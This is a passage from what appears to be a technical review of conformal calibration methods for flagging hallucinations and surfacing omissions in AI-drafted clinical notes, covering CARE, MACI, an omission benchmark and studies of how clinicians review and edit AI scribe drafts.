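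To measure this effect, Bedi and colleagues changed some of the hallucination labels in the calibration documents to "supported", recalibrated, and tested the new threshold against the original labels. The table gives the percentage of documents with an unflagged hallucination, again for a 15% target.

| Hallucinations mislabelled as supported | ACI-Bench | MIMIC-BHC | MIMIC-CXR | Priv-DS | SumPubMed |
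|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 12.5% | 5.7% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| 20%, at random | 14.7% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| 50%, at random | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Mainly those the judge also scored as supported | 17.3% | 16.2% | 11.8% | 27.1% | 6.6% |

Random labelling errors do little damage when they are rare, partly because many of the affected documents contain more than one hallucination, so a document still counts as a failure if the labeller overlooks one of them. Errors are more dangerous when the labeller misses the same hallucinations as the judge. Overlooking a hallucination that the judge scores at 0.1 changes nothing, because any sensible threshold would flag it, but overlooking one that scores 0.9 removes an example that would have pushed the threshold up. If the labeller instead marks a supported sentence as a hallucination, the mistake can only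 add flags.

On ACI-Bench, GPT-5 missed about half of the hallucinations that clinicians marked. These real labeling errors are closer to the bottom two rows than to the 20% row. The comparison is loose, since Bedi and colleagues added their errors to any mistakes GPT-5 had already made. But no clinician has checked the labels in Priv-DS, the dataset most sensitive to label errors that match the judge's own.

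A team that knows what fraction of hallucinations its labeller misses could set a lower target hallucination rate to compensate. When half were missed at random, Bedi and colleagues halved the target to 7.5%, and the true rates were between 5.7% and 12.2%. They don't recommend relying on this adjustment, because it is valid only if the errors are random and their rate is known. Calibrating on clinicians' labels removes the errors that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini share, though clinicians make mistakes too.

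### A new drafting model

Bedi and colleagues also replaced Llama-3.3-70B with three other drafting models, labelling the new drafts and recalibrating each time.

| Drafting model | ACI-Bench: notes with a miss | ACI-Bench: sentences flagged | MIMIC-BHC: documents with a miss | MIMIC-BHC: sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 13.7% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 37.8% | 12.3% | 36.8% |
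| GPT-5-mini | 14.5% | 48.3% | 11.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 62.0% | 12.7% | 44.8% |

Recalibration kept the risk within the target every time, but the reviewing work roughly tripled or quadrupled.

Some of the extra flags are correct. On ACI-Bench, 13.5% of GPT-5's notes had a miss, so there were at least 0.135 missed hallucinations per note. CARE caught 99.0% of the hallucinations, so those misses were 1% of the total, and GPT-5's notes must have contained at least 13 labelled hallucinations each on average, compared with about 1.2 for Llama's. The flags on GPT-5's notes must therefore be right much more often than they would be at Llama's hallucination rate. These figures don't show whether the hallucinated sentences are dangerous inventions or harmless additions such as standard advice.

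Nobody has published what happens when a hospital changes the drafting model and keeps the old threshold, but most notes could end up with hallucinations that the threshold misses. If it still caught 87.5% of hallucinations in notes with 13 each, and the misses were independent, 82% of notes would contain at least one missed hallucination.

### Conformal filtering of retrieval-based answers

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses outside medicine. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents found by a search. They skipped the search and gave the models a suitable reference each time, which makes the task fairly similar to drafting a note from a transcript. The models wrote short biographies based on Wikipedia pages, worked on competition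 mathematics problems, and answered real questions typed into a search engine. A program then filtered the answers by Mohri and Hashimoto's method.

Because that method counts an empty answer as a success, Chen and colleagues added four measures of usefulness:

- the share of answers with at least one claim left;
- the share of those non-empty answers in which every claim is correct;
- the share of all answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question;
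- the same share, counting only answers that had enough information before filtering.

The last measure separates damage done by the filter from gaps the drafting model had already left. A filter that cut the telephone note to "Dry cough for two weeks" would do well on the first two measures but fail the last two for a reader who wanted to know which tablets the patient should now be taking.

At strict targets, every scorer Chen and colleagues tried lost most of its ability to keep true claims, and many answers ended up empty. Using a larger model as the scorer did not reliably help. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports figures for a related task in which the system searches several times before answering. At a 95% target, only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers had anything left, depending on the model and the question set. In the worst case, 96.4% of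 all answers, including empty ones, counted as fully supported, but only 71.7% of the non-empty answers did.

The small calibration sets explain part of this. Each had 30 answers, so a 95% target allowed no failures, and a single confident false claim could set the threshold for every answer. Still, CARE could give a hospital the equivalent result, a note with every sentence flagged.

Chen and colleagues then tested the effect of mismatched calibration data by setting thresholds on the 50 GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had annotated and applying them to answers from smaller open models. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target in many settings, especially at strict targets and most clearly in mathematics. Some entailment scorers met the target with one model, but only by removing most of the true claims, and their results differed with other models. For a hospital,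 the nearest equivalent is a supplier replacing the drafting model without recalibrating the threshold.

In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, called distractors. GPT-5-nano wrote the distractors, and the team kept only those that the model judged it might have produced itself. Reliability fell sharply as the share of distractors grew. Adding distractors to the calibration answers too restored reliability to the target, as long as the team didn't underestimate how many there would be. But the threshold became so strict that far more answers were empty. Calibration can adjust for a worse drafting model, but it doesn't help the scorer recognise the new errors.

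A quarter of all true claims is a lot to replace, and these false claims were designed to be convincing. Ordinary changes in a hospital's notes would probably do less damage.

### Thresholds that adapt to the group or prompt

If one threshold protects some documents better than others, the obvious reply is to use several. Noh and colleagues' method, which they call MACI, calibrates a separate threshold for each group of questions. It also changes how the system decides what to keep:

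1. Three language models each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and the system takes a weighted average.
2. The system sorts the claims from most to least probable.
3. It multiplies the probabilities together, one claim at a time, and keeps going as long as the product stays at or above the group's threshold. A random draw decides whether to include one more claim at the boundary.

Four claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70 have running products of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first three, ignoring the random draw. If the errors are independent, the product estimates the chance that everything kept so far is true. This makes the method sensitive to length, unlike a simple threshold. It can also be severe. If a long note had 44 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the same threshold would keep only ten.

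Noh and colleagues tested MACI on MedLFQA, a collection of long answers to medical questions, mostly written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of claims each method kept. The middle method, by Cherian and colleagues, adjusts the threshold to features of the question and answer.

| Target share of answers with no false claims | One threshold | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
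| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

All three methods met the 80% target overall. In the highest-risk group, MACI came within about one percentage point of the target, while the single threshold reached only 73%.

The gain in retained text is large, but separate thresholds are probably not the main reason. MACI also uses better scores and the multiplication rule, and Noh and colleagues show that combining several models increased retention. Rubashevskii and colleagues changed only the threshold and found almost no gain. Their method uses a prompt's wording to predict how strict the threshold needs to be, rescales the claim scores to match, and then calibrates one threshold for the rescaled scores. For Mistral 7B's answers in eight categories, with an 80% target, this reduced the average gap between a category's result and the target from 3.60 percentage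 points to 0.87. A separate threshold for each category reduced the gap to 0.33, but that requires knowing every prompt's category.

Answers averaged 3.73 claims with the adaptive method and 3.66 with a single threshold, and both methods deleted about 82% of the correct claims. The adaptive method deleted more where the single threshold had been too lax and less where it had been too strict. Its results varied more across random splits.

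Rubashevskii and colleagues' only medical test used multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the set of answers the system kept included the right one more often than the target rate on Professional Medicine questions and less often on Clinical Knowledge questions. The adaptive method came closer to the target on both. Neither team tested visit notes or discharge summaries, and MedLFQA's labels concern whether a claim is true, not whether a transcript supports it.

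Adaptive thresholds still depend on representative calibration data. When Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier questions and tested it on harder ones, the share of answers without false claims fell below the 80% target, to 68%, 65% and 77% in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. They then resampled the calibration questions to resemble the new ones more closely, which requires no new labels. The shares changed to 76%, 84% and 75%, an improvement in the first two groups but a slight decline in the high-risk group.

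### When to label again

Each hallucination label applies to one generated sentence. A new drafting model writes new sentences, which need new labels, but the old labels can be reused with a new scoring model, which only has to rescore the old sentences.

| Change | What the hospital needs to do |
|---|---|
| New drafting model or version | Label new drafts and recalibrate |
| New note template or drafting prompt | Label new drafts and recalibrate |
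| New scoring model, or new instructions for it | Rescore the old drafts and recalibrate; no new labels |
| New rule for what counts as supported | Relabel the old drafts and recalibrate |
| New specialty or clinic | Label drafts from it, and consider a separate threshold |
| Longer notes | Label a sample of the longer notes and recalibrate |
| Shorter notes | The old threshold is probably safe; recalibrating may reduce the flags |

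A hospital may not know that its supplier has changed the model, so the contract should require notice. It also helps to track the share of sentences flagged, which requires no labels. A jump from 14% to 38%, for example, would be a clear sign of change, but a steady share doesn't prove that the threshold still works.

Recalibrating the omission rule at a 15% target takes at least 19 documents. The hallucination rule can run on fewer, but it is sensible to use more than the minimum for both. With 25 calibration notes from ACI-Bench, CARE had to flag 34 source sentences per note as possible omissions. That number fell to 22 with 50 notes and 17 with 75. Bedi and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 documents bring the workload close to its level with the full calibration set.

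Using more documents to calibrate the hallucination threshold mainly makes the true miss rate depend less on which documents happen to be sampled. At a 15% target, the standard deviation of that rate is about five percentage points with 50 documents and 3.5 with 100. About 100 documents is therefore a reasonable aim, and a hospital that wants separate thresholds for four specialties needs about 100 for each. The documents should come from many clinicians and patients, since 100 notes by one doctor mostly reflect that doctor's habits.

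Drafting, labelling and scoring 100 documents with the models that Bedi and colleagues used costs about $6 for ACI-Bench and $114 for Priv-DS. Clinicians' labels cost far more. A clinician who spent ten seconds on each sentence would need about seven and a half hours to label 100 ACI-Bench notes, and much longer to label discharge summaries based on hundreds of source sentences.

A smaller sample can serve as an alarm between recalibrations, but only for large changes. Suppose a hospital labels 30 recent notes and investigates if nine or more contain an unflagged hallucination. If the true rate is still 15%, this check will raise a false alarm less than 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 30%, the check will detect the change only 57% of the time. Labelling 100 notes and investigating if 22 or more contain an unflagged hallucination would detect the same change about 97% of the time,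 but 100 labelled notes are already enough to recalibrate.

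## Omissions: the errors that withholding cannot catch and can add to

Even a well-maintained threshold cannot flag the penicillin allergy missing from the telephone note, because the draft has no sentence about it to score. Withholding can also create an omission if the system withholds a supported line, such as the one about the blood pressure check, and nobody puts it back.

### How much content withholding can remove

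Let C be a draft's completeness, g the share of its supported statements that the system withholds, and ρ the share of those that a clinician restores. If every supported statement carries an equal share of the important facts, and no fact appears twice, completeness after review is

C × (1 − g(1 − ρ)).

The telephone draft contains four of the six important facts. If one of its four supported lines is withheld and not restored, completeness falls to 4/6 × 3/4 = 3/6. In ClinTrace's results for HuatuoGPT, lowering coverage to 80% withheld only 6% of the supported sentences, but lowering it to 40% withheld 48% of them. If a clinician restored half of that 48%, the drafts would still be 24% less complete than before withholding.

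CARE leaves flagged sentences in place, so content disappears only if the clinician deletes it. But a hurried clinician might treat a flag as an instruction to delete. In the 15 ACI-Bench notes that clinicians also labelled, GPT-5 counted 27 omissions, or 1.8 per note. CARE flags about 2.7 supported sentences per ACI-Bench note. Deleting all of these supported sentences could therefore remove more than the drafting model left out, although some are unimportant and others repeat facts that appear elsewhere.

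### Measuring faithfulness and completeness together

Researchers noticed this tension before large language models took over the task. Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, pointed out that a summary made of sentences copied from the source is always faithful, even if the sentences are irrelevant. They therefore compared each summary with both the source and a clinician's reference summary. Let T be the content that the source and the reference share, and H the part of T that the system's summary includes. Then

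faithfulness-adjusted precision P = H / all content in the system's summary

faithfulness-adjusted recall R = H / T.

The recall measure is close to completeness, but it excludes anything that appears only in the reference, since the model had no access to it. Shing and colleagues combined the two measures in a score that favours recall, F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R). For the telephone note, F₃ is 0.68 with nothing withheld. Withholding only the false chest examination raises it to 0.69, but withholding the blood pressure check as well lowers it to 0.53.

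In Shing and colleagues' experiments on the brief hospital course, a model that copied sentences from the record had a recall of 69.7% and a precision of 15.3%. When a second model condensed the copied text, precision rose to 34.1% and recall fell to 23.6%. Shing and colleagues argue that recall often matters more in clinical use, because a clinician can ignore surplus text but can't read what is missing. This is a good argument about irrelevant text but a weaker one about invented text, and their precision measure counts both the same way.

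Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, tested whether removing unsupported text from the training data would help. Clinicians had written the hospital courses used as training references, often drawing on information absent from the available notes. By an automatic check, 59% of the sentences in these references lacked full support. The team trained the same model on the original references, on a filtered set that excluded the worst-supported references, and on versions in which another model had rewritten the unsupported sentences.

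| Training references | Medical terms in the summary with no match in the source | Supported reference terms that the summary includes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Filtered | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Rewritten, closer to the source | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten, freer wording | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Filtering halved the rate of unsupported terms but slightly lowered recall, while rewriting improved both. A different filter, which dropped every hospital stay without an admission note, lowered recall by seven points. These filters removed training examples rather than lines from a finished draft, so the results apply to withholding only by analogy. Still, they suggest that repairing a doubtful sentence can preserve content that would be lost by discarding it.

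The paper's opening example shows that rewriting can remove one error and add another. In the original sentence, a patient was coughing and received two cough medicines that aren't in the source notes. The rewritten sentence keeps the cough and drops the medicines, but adds that she was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she reached the ward. According to the source notes, she had come off BiPAP before the transfer. A check that only matches medical terms would miss this error, because "BiPAP" and "cough" both appear in the source. The 3.8% figure comes from such a check, so it probably understates the errors.

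Later work has continued trying to improve both faithfulness and completeness. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, had the model plan each sentence around important medical terms selected from the record beforehand. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a method in which a detector marks unsupported passages and the model is instructed to revise them while preserving the supported content.

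### A benchmark of missing facts

None of these methods shows a clinician what a particular note lacks. The obvious way to find out is to have a second model read the transcript and the note and report anything important that is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works.

They needed notes with a known gap, and clinicians' reference notes turned out to be unsuitable as an answer key. An audit of 98 of them found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, and an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The team therefore built the key from the transcripts:

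1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and three further model checks look for unsupported, trivial or leaked items.
2. The team uses the list to repair the reference note, which becomes the clean version.
3. They make a second version that differs by one error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one.
4. Models from different families check that a removed fact is really gone and that the note still reads naturally.

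Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed the check. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appear in more than one place. The benchmark therefore also includes notes that still contain a fragment of the removed fact, and notes that restate it in full elsewhere.

Each judge scored both versions of a note separately. The main measure was the share of pairs in which the flawed version got the lower score, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. The team tried eight designs, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Across the designs, this share was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

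Detecting omissions is even harder in a real clinic, where there is no clean version of the note for comparison. The design with the best omission score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Two yes-or-no designs caught 40% to 42% of the omissions, but they also flagged about 32% of the clean notes.

### Why different prompts did not solve the problem

The judge can check an invented examination against the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no sentence in the note to check. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which models did much worse at finding deleted text than inserted text, even with the original and edited documents side by side. Marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the loss, but doing this in a clinical note would require already knowing what was missing.

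The team tried several changes to the prompt. Their company's production judge included the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve the omission score, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556, still near chance. A program that repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the best ones found apparent improvements, but these disappeared on consultations it had not used.

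Allowing more reasoning raised a plain judge's omission score from 0.570 to 0.670 on a separate set of 151 pairs. The choice of model matters too. With an ordinary prompt that mentioned completeness, a Gemini model caught 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and flagged at most 3.6% of the clean ones. That model can't run without reasoning, so the test does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of reasoning. The near-chance results on single notes come from one model family with reasoning switched off, and they may not apply to every judge.

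### Checking one fact at a time

The largest improvement came from having the system list what the transcript establishes and look for each item in the note, instead of asking whether anything is missing. In the telephone example, "Is the penicillin allergy in the note?" has a definite answer that a model can check.

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without using the note. A second step discards weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The system then labels each fact present, partly present or absent, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

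The final rule for flagging a note matters as much as the list of facts. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average, and the mean share of facts present was 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. On the separate set, a threshold on that average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both flagged 2.1% of the clean notes.

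The other successful method used a single prompt from the automatic search, which tells the model to list the facts and then check them. The method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs. It became useful only when the model had room to reason.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
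| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Notes flagged when a restatement survives elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission like those in the benchmark, the pipeline would flag 49 of them and miss the other 151. It would also flag 22 clean notes. The single prompt would flag 74 of the notes with omissions, miss 126, and flag 50 clean notes. Most flags would be right, but a note without a flag would be only slightly more likely than average to be complete.

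The failure on restated facts is less serious than it looks, because the information is still somewhere in the note. But in 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving mention is under a different heading. A doctor who reads only the allergy section would miss an allergy that appears only in the plan.

The pipeline may have an unfair advantage because it resembles the way the team built the benchmark. A cruder fact-checking method with different prompts ranked omissions about equally well, which is somewhat reassuring. The team also selected ten cases in which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, and a physician who didn't know which system had produced which answer sided with the pipeline in all ten. However, that physician is one of the authors, and the team sells evaluation tools.

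Results on real scribe notes are a better guide for a hospital. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from the three products that Fox and colleagues had audited. With the benchmark thresholds, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the notes with no verified errors. After the team reset its threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those with no verified errors, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for an ordinary judge. Fact-by-fact checking still did better, but by much less than on the benchmark. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit used a strict standard for upholding errors.

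Checking whether each transcript fact appears in the note cannot replace a support score, because adding an invented examination doesn't remove any of those facts. The pipeline's score for added or altered content was only 0.661. A hospital needs one check for unsupported statements and another for missing ones, and CARE uses both.

### How CARE looks for omissions

CARE's second component highlights source sentences that the clinician may want to add to the draft. GPT-5-mini gives each source sentence two scores, each the average of five votes. The first score, importance, estimates whether a good summary should include the sentence. The second score estimates how much of the sentence is missing from the draft, from 0 (fully covered) to 1 (omitted). CARE highlights a sentence when both scores reach their thresholds.

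With invented scores and both thresholds at 0.5, the telephone call might look like this:

| Said in the call | Importance | Missing | Surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm allergic to penicillin" | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| "Ring at once if you cough up blood" | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| "I've had this cough for two weeks" | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |
| "Sorry, the line is bad today" | 0.0 | 1.0 | No |

Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds with the aim that CARE fails to surface, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions. Documents without omissions count as zero. If CARE misses one of a document's 20 omissions, that document counts as 0.05, whereas the hallucination rule counts any miss as a complete failure.

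### Why the two thresholds need joint calibration

Kuwahara and colleagues had already calibrated a threshold on importance alone, for summaries made of sentences copied from the source. Their guarantee concerns how many important sentences the summary keeps, rather than whether the remaining claims are true, as in conformal factuality. The same approach works for omissions, but it surfaces every important sentence, including those already in the draft. On ACI-Bench, it surfaced 57.3% of the source.

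Adding a second threshold afterwards to shorten the list breaks the guarantee. Suppose a document has 20 omissions and the importance threshold misses two, or 10%. If a second threshold then hides five of the other 18, CARE misses seven, or 35%. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated second threshold, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 18.8% (MIMIC-CXR) and 49.8% (MIMIC-BHC), above the target on every dataset.

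CARE therefore calibrates the thresholds as a pair, using fixed-sequence testing. Each threshold can take 21 values from 0 to 1, which gives 441 possible pairs.

1. Before looking at the calibration results, CARE orders the pairs by the sum of their two thresholds, lowest first. The first pair surfaces the whole source.
2. For each pair in turn, it tests the hypothesis that the true average share of missed omissions is above 15%.
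3. If the calibration results would be sufficiently unlikely under that hypothesis, with a p-value of 0.05 or less, CARE certifies the pair and moves to the next one. Otherwise it stops.
4. It uses the certified pair that surfaces the fewest sentences.

Testing 441 pairs independently would let some bad ones pass by luck. CARE instead tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so it cannot certify any bad pair without first certifying the earliest bad pair in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The disadvantage is that CARE may stop before reaching a good pair with less work. Compared with an unrestricted search, which has no such guarantee, CARE surfaces 1.08 to 1.09 times as many sentences on the three datasets with long documents, 1.58 times as many on ACI-Bench and 2.51 times as many on MIMIC-CXR.

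The minimum of 19 calibration documents also follows from the test. The lowest possible p-value, reached when none of the n documents has a missed omission, is (1 − 0.15)ⁿ, which is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19. By the same formula, a 10% target needs at least 29 documents and a 5% target at least 59. With too few documents, CARE certifies nothing and surfaces the entire source.

### The reading that remains

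These are the average results for the 15% target over 100 random splits:

| Dataset | Source sentences surfaced | Share of the source | Average share of omissions missed | Documents with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 2.1 | 26.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| ACI-Bench | 15.2 | 29.3% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| MIMIC-BHC | 71.4 | 62.0% | 10.4% | 63.0% |
| Priv-DS | 235.8 | 65.7% | 9.1% | 93.6% |
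| SumPubMed | 122.4 | 72.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% |

CARE meets the target everywhere, but on long documents it requires an unreasonable amount of reading. At ten seconds per sentence, a clinician would need about 39 minutes to check the 236 sentences that CARE surfaces for one Priv-DS admission. About 19% of them repeat content that CARE has already surfaced, so collapsing duplicates would leave roughly 190 sentences, which is still most of the record.

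Few of the sentences CARE surfaces are real omissions. In ACI-Bench, it surfaces about ten sentences for each omission it finds, based on the 1.8 omissions per note in the labelled sample. In MIMIC-BHC, it surfaces between four and five for each, based on about 17 omissions per document in the labelled sample. These estimates are rough because they combine small samples with averages for the full datasets.

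The lists are so long because the thresholds are low. In a representative split on ACI-Bench, the thresholds were 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for missing content. With five votes and scores in steps of 0.1, a source sentence needs only two votes for "relevant", the middle grade, and one vote that the draft covers it only partly to be listed. CARE needs thresholds this low because GPT-5-mini gives some real omissions low scores.

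Compression also contributes to omissions. In the 16 labelled MIMIC-BHC documents, GPT-5 labelled about 36 source sentences per document as important, while the drafts average about 17 sentences. One summary sentence can combine several source sentences, and some omissions may be reasonable decisions about space. The clinicians nevertheless agreed well about the omissions, with an F1 of 0.85 between the two clinicians and 0.80 between GPT-5 and the clinicians. On ACI-Bench, the F1 scores were 0.72 and 0.66. CARE's thresholds missed an average of 6.7% of omissions there by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, but 15 notes with about two omissions each are too few to establish the true rate.

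The 15% target doesn't guarantee that CARE surfaces every omission in a document. On the three datasets with long documents, 56% to 94% of documents still have at least one omission that CARE misses (last column of the table). A stricter definition of failure, which counted any missed omission, would require surfacing much more of the source. For a document with 17 omissions, keeping the chance of any miss below 15% would require missing only about 1% of omissions, if misses were independent. CARE now misses about 10% on MIMIC-BHC while surfacing 62% of the source.

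Better importance scores are probably the most promising way to shorten the lists. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a detector to predict which source sentences clinicians include, using clinician-written summaries from before language models were widely used. The detector then flags high-scoring sentences that a new draft doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from this detector, compared with 3.3 from a full language-model pipeline. The count is generous because it includes candidates that only one clinician confirmed. A detector trained this way may also learn to overlook the facts that clinicians tended to leave out of past summaries.

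### Omissions created by withholding

CARE's two components have separate guarantees. The omission check compares the source with the full draft, including flagged sentences, which makes sense while those sentences stay visible. In the heart failure note, CARE flags the correct advice about a low-salt diet, and the clinician can still read it. If a hospital adapted the system to hide flagged sentences, that advice would disappear from the note. The omission check would still count it as present, so it wouldn't show the doctor's original words.

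A system that hides or deletes statements should therefore run its omission check on the remaining text and calibrate that check on drafts filtered the same way. The system could reuse importance scores, since they depend only on the source. This would save most of the cost on long records, because importance scoring accounts for most of CARE's $0.87 cost per Priv-DS admission.

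## What clinicians need from the review step and how well review works

Flags and omission lists improve a record only if clinicians check the right lines and make the right changes. The baseline for measuring any benefit is how well clinicians review drafts without flags.

### Review without flags

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care physicians answered messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four. They sent more than a third of the erroneous drafts unedited.

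A reply to a message may be harder to check than a visit note. The clinician who signs a visit note was part of the conversation and may notice, for example, that the note reports a chest exam that never happened. An error in a reply may be visible only to someone who opens the patient's record. The simulation was also small, with 80 chances to catch an error.

In live use, clinicians seem to be choosier. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all of them needed editing before sending. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations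 between patients and primary care physicians. If careful checking uses up the time a draft saves, busy clinicians have a reason to check less carefully.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in visit notes that an AI scribe drafted in ordinary use. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used the scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the rated drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose in the plan or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

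The scribe's supplier measured the editing in 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Physicians' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians may have read the notes they left unchanged, since they had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. But the number of edits doesn't show whether a physician read a good draft carefully or signed it without reading. The error rates also depend on how carefully physicians read, because they include only the errors physicians noticed. Nobody compared the drafts with recordings of the visits.

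*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes 20 clinicians who used a scribe for 248 notes, totalling 44,589 words. The clinicians did more to fill gaps than to remove text, adding 18,140 words and deleting 2,274. In at least half of the notes they deleted nothing. They may have deleted little because the drafts contained little false content, or because they missed some of what was false.

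The most encouraging figure comes from a study cited in *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. In that study, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition only transcribes dictation, and many of its mistakes are odd words that stand out. A language model's errors may be harder to catch because its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot.

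In the comparison by Bergman and colleagues described earlier, which Fox and colleagues cite, unaided clinicians noticed a problem in only about a quarter of the faulty notes. This figure assumes that all the automated reviewer's findings were genuine.

### Why clinicians edit

Not every edit corrects an error, as two studies from the University of California, Irvine show.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scribe drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. The researchers sorted 713 edited passages by subject, counting some under more than one. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0%, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. In one medication edit, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Only 7.2% of the passages involved tone or the degree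 of certainty. These results suggest that clinicians do correct facts, but the researchers had no recordings of the visits and could not tell which edits fixed errors and which added new information.

The second study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), interviewed 30 clinicians about their reasons for editing. Twenty-six described edits to make notes more professional or easier to review, 25 mentioned detail that their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 17 mentioned the accuracy of the record. These figures count the people who raised each subject, not the edits they made, but they show that much editing has nothing to do with hallucinations.

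Some of the corrections they described were serious. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Several clinicians also said that scribes removed the doctor's hedges, turning "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. A support checker should catch this kind of error, because the hedge is in the transcript but missing from the draft.

Both studies recommend a fixed routine for checking drafts. The first suggests prioritizing medication names and doses, test and procedure details, the patient's identity, and the certainty of diagnoses. This list overlaps with the most common types of error that Fox and colleagues counted. Such a routine is also useful when the system flags statements, because clinicians then check the most dangerous details even if the system has not flagged them.

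### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a clinician to delete a correct sentence because the system flagged it, or to overlook a false one because the system did not. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* makes the same distinction between following wrong advice and failing to act without a prompt. When a system withholds poorly supported statements, the greater danger is probably that the clinician will assume an unflagged hallucination has already been checked.

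*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

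An explicit wrong rating has more influence than the absence of a flag, so the effect on unflagged sentences may be smaller. But the order of events is realistic, since a clinician who sees a checker catch several errors in the first week may trust it more than its miss rate justifies.

Other work also suggests that training partly protects clinicians. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents at two levels of training, the odds ratio for the protective effect of training was 0.09. With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

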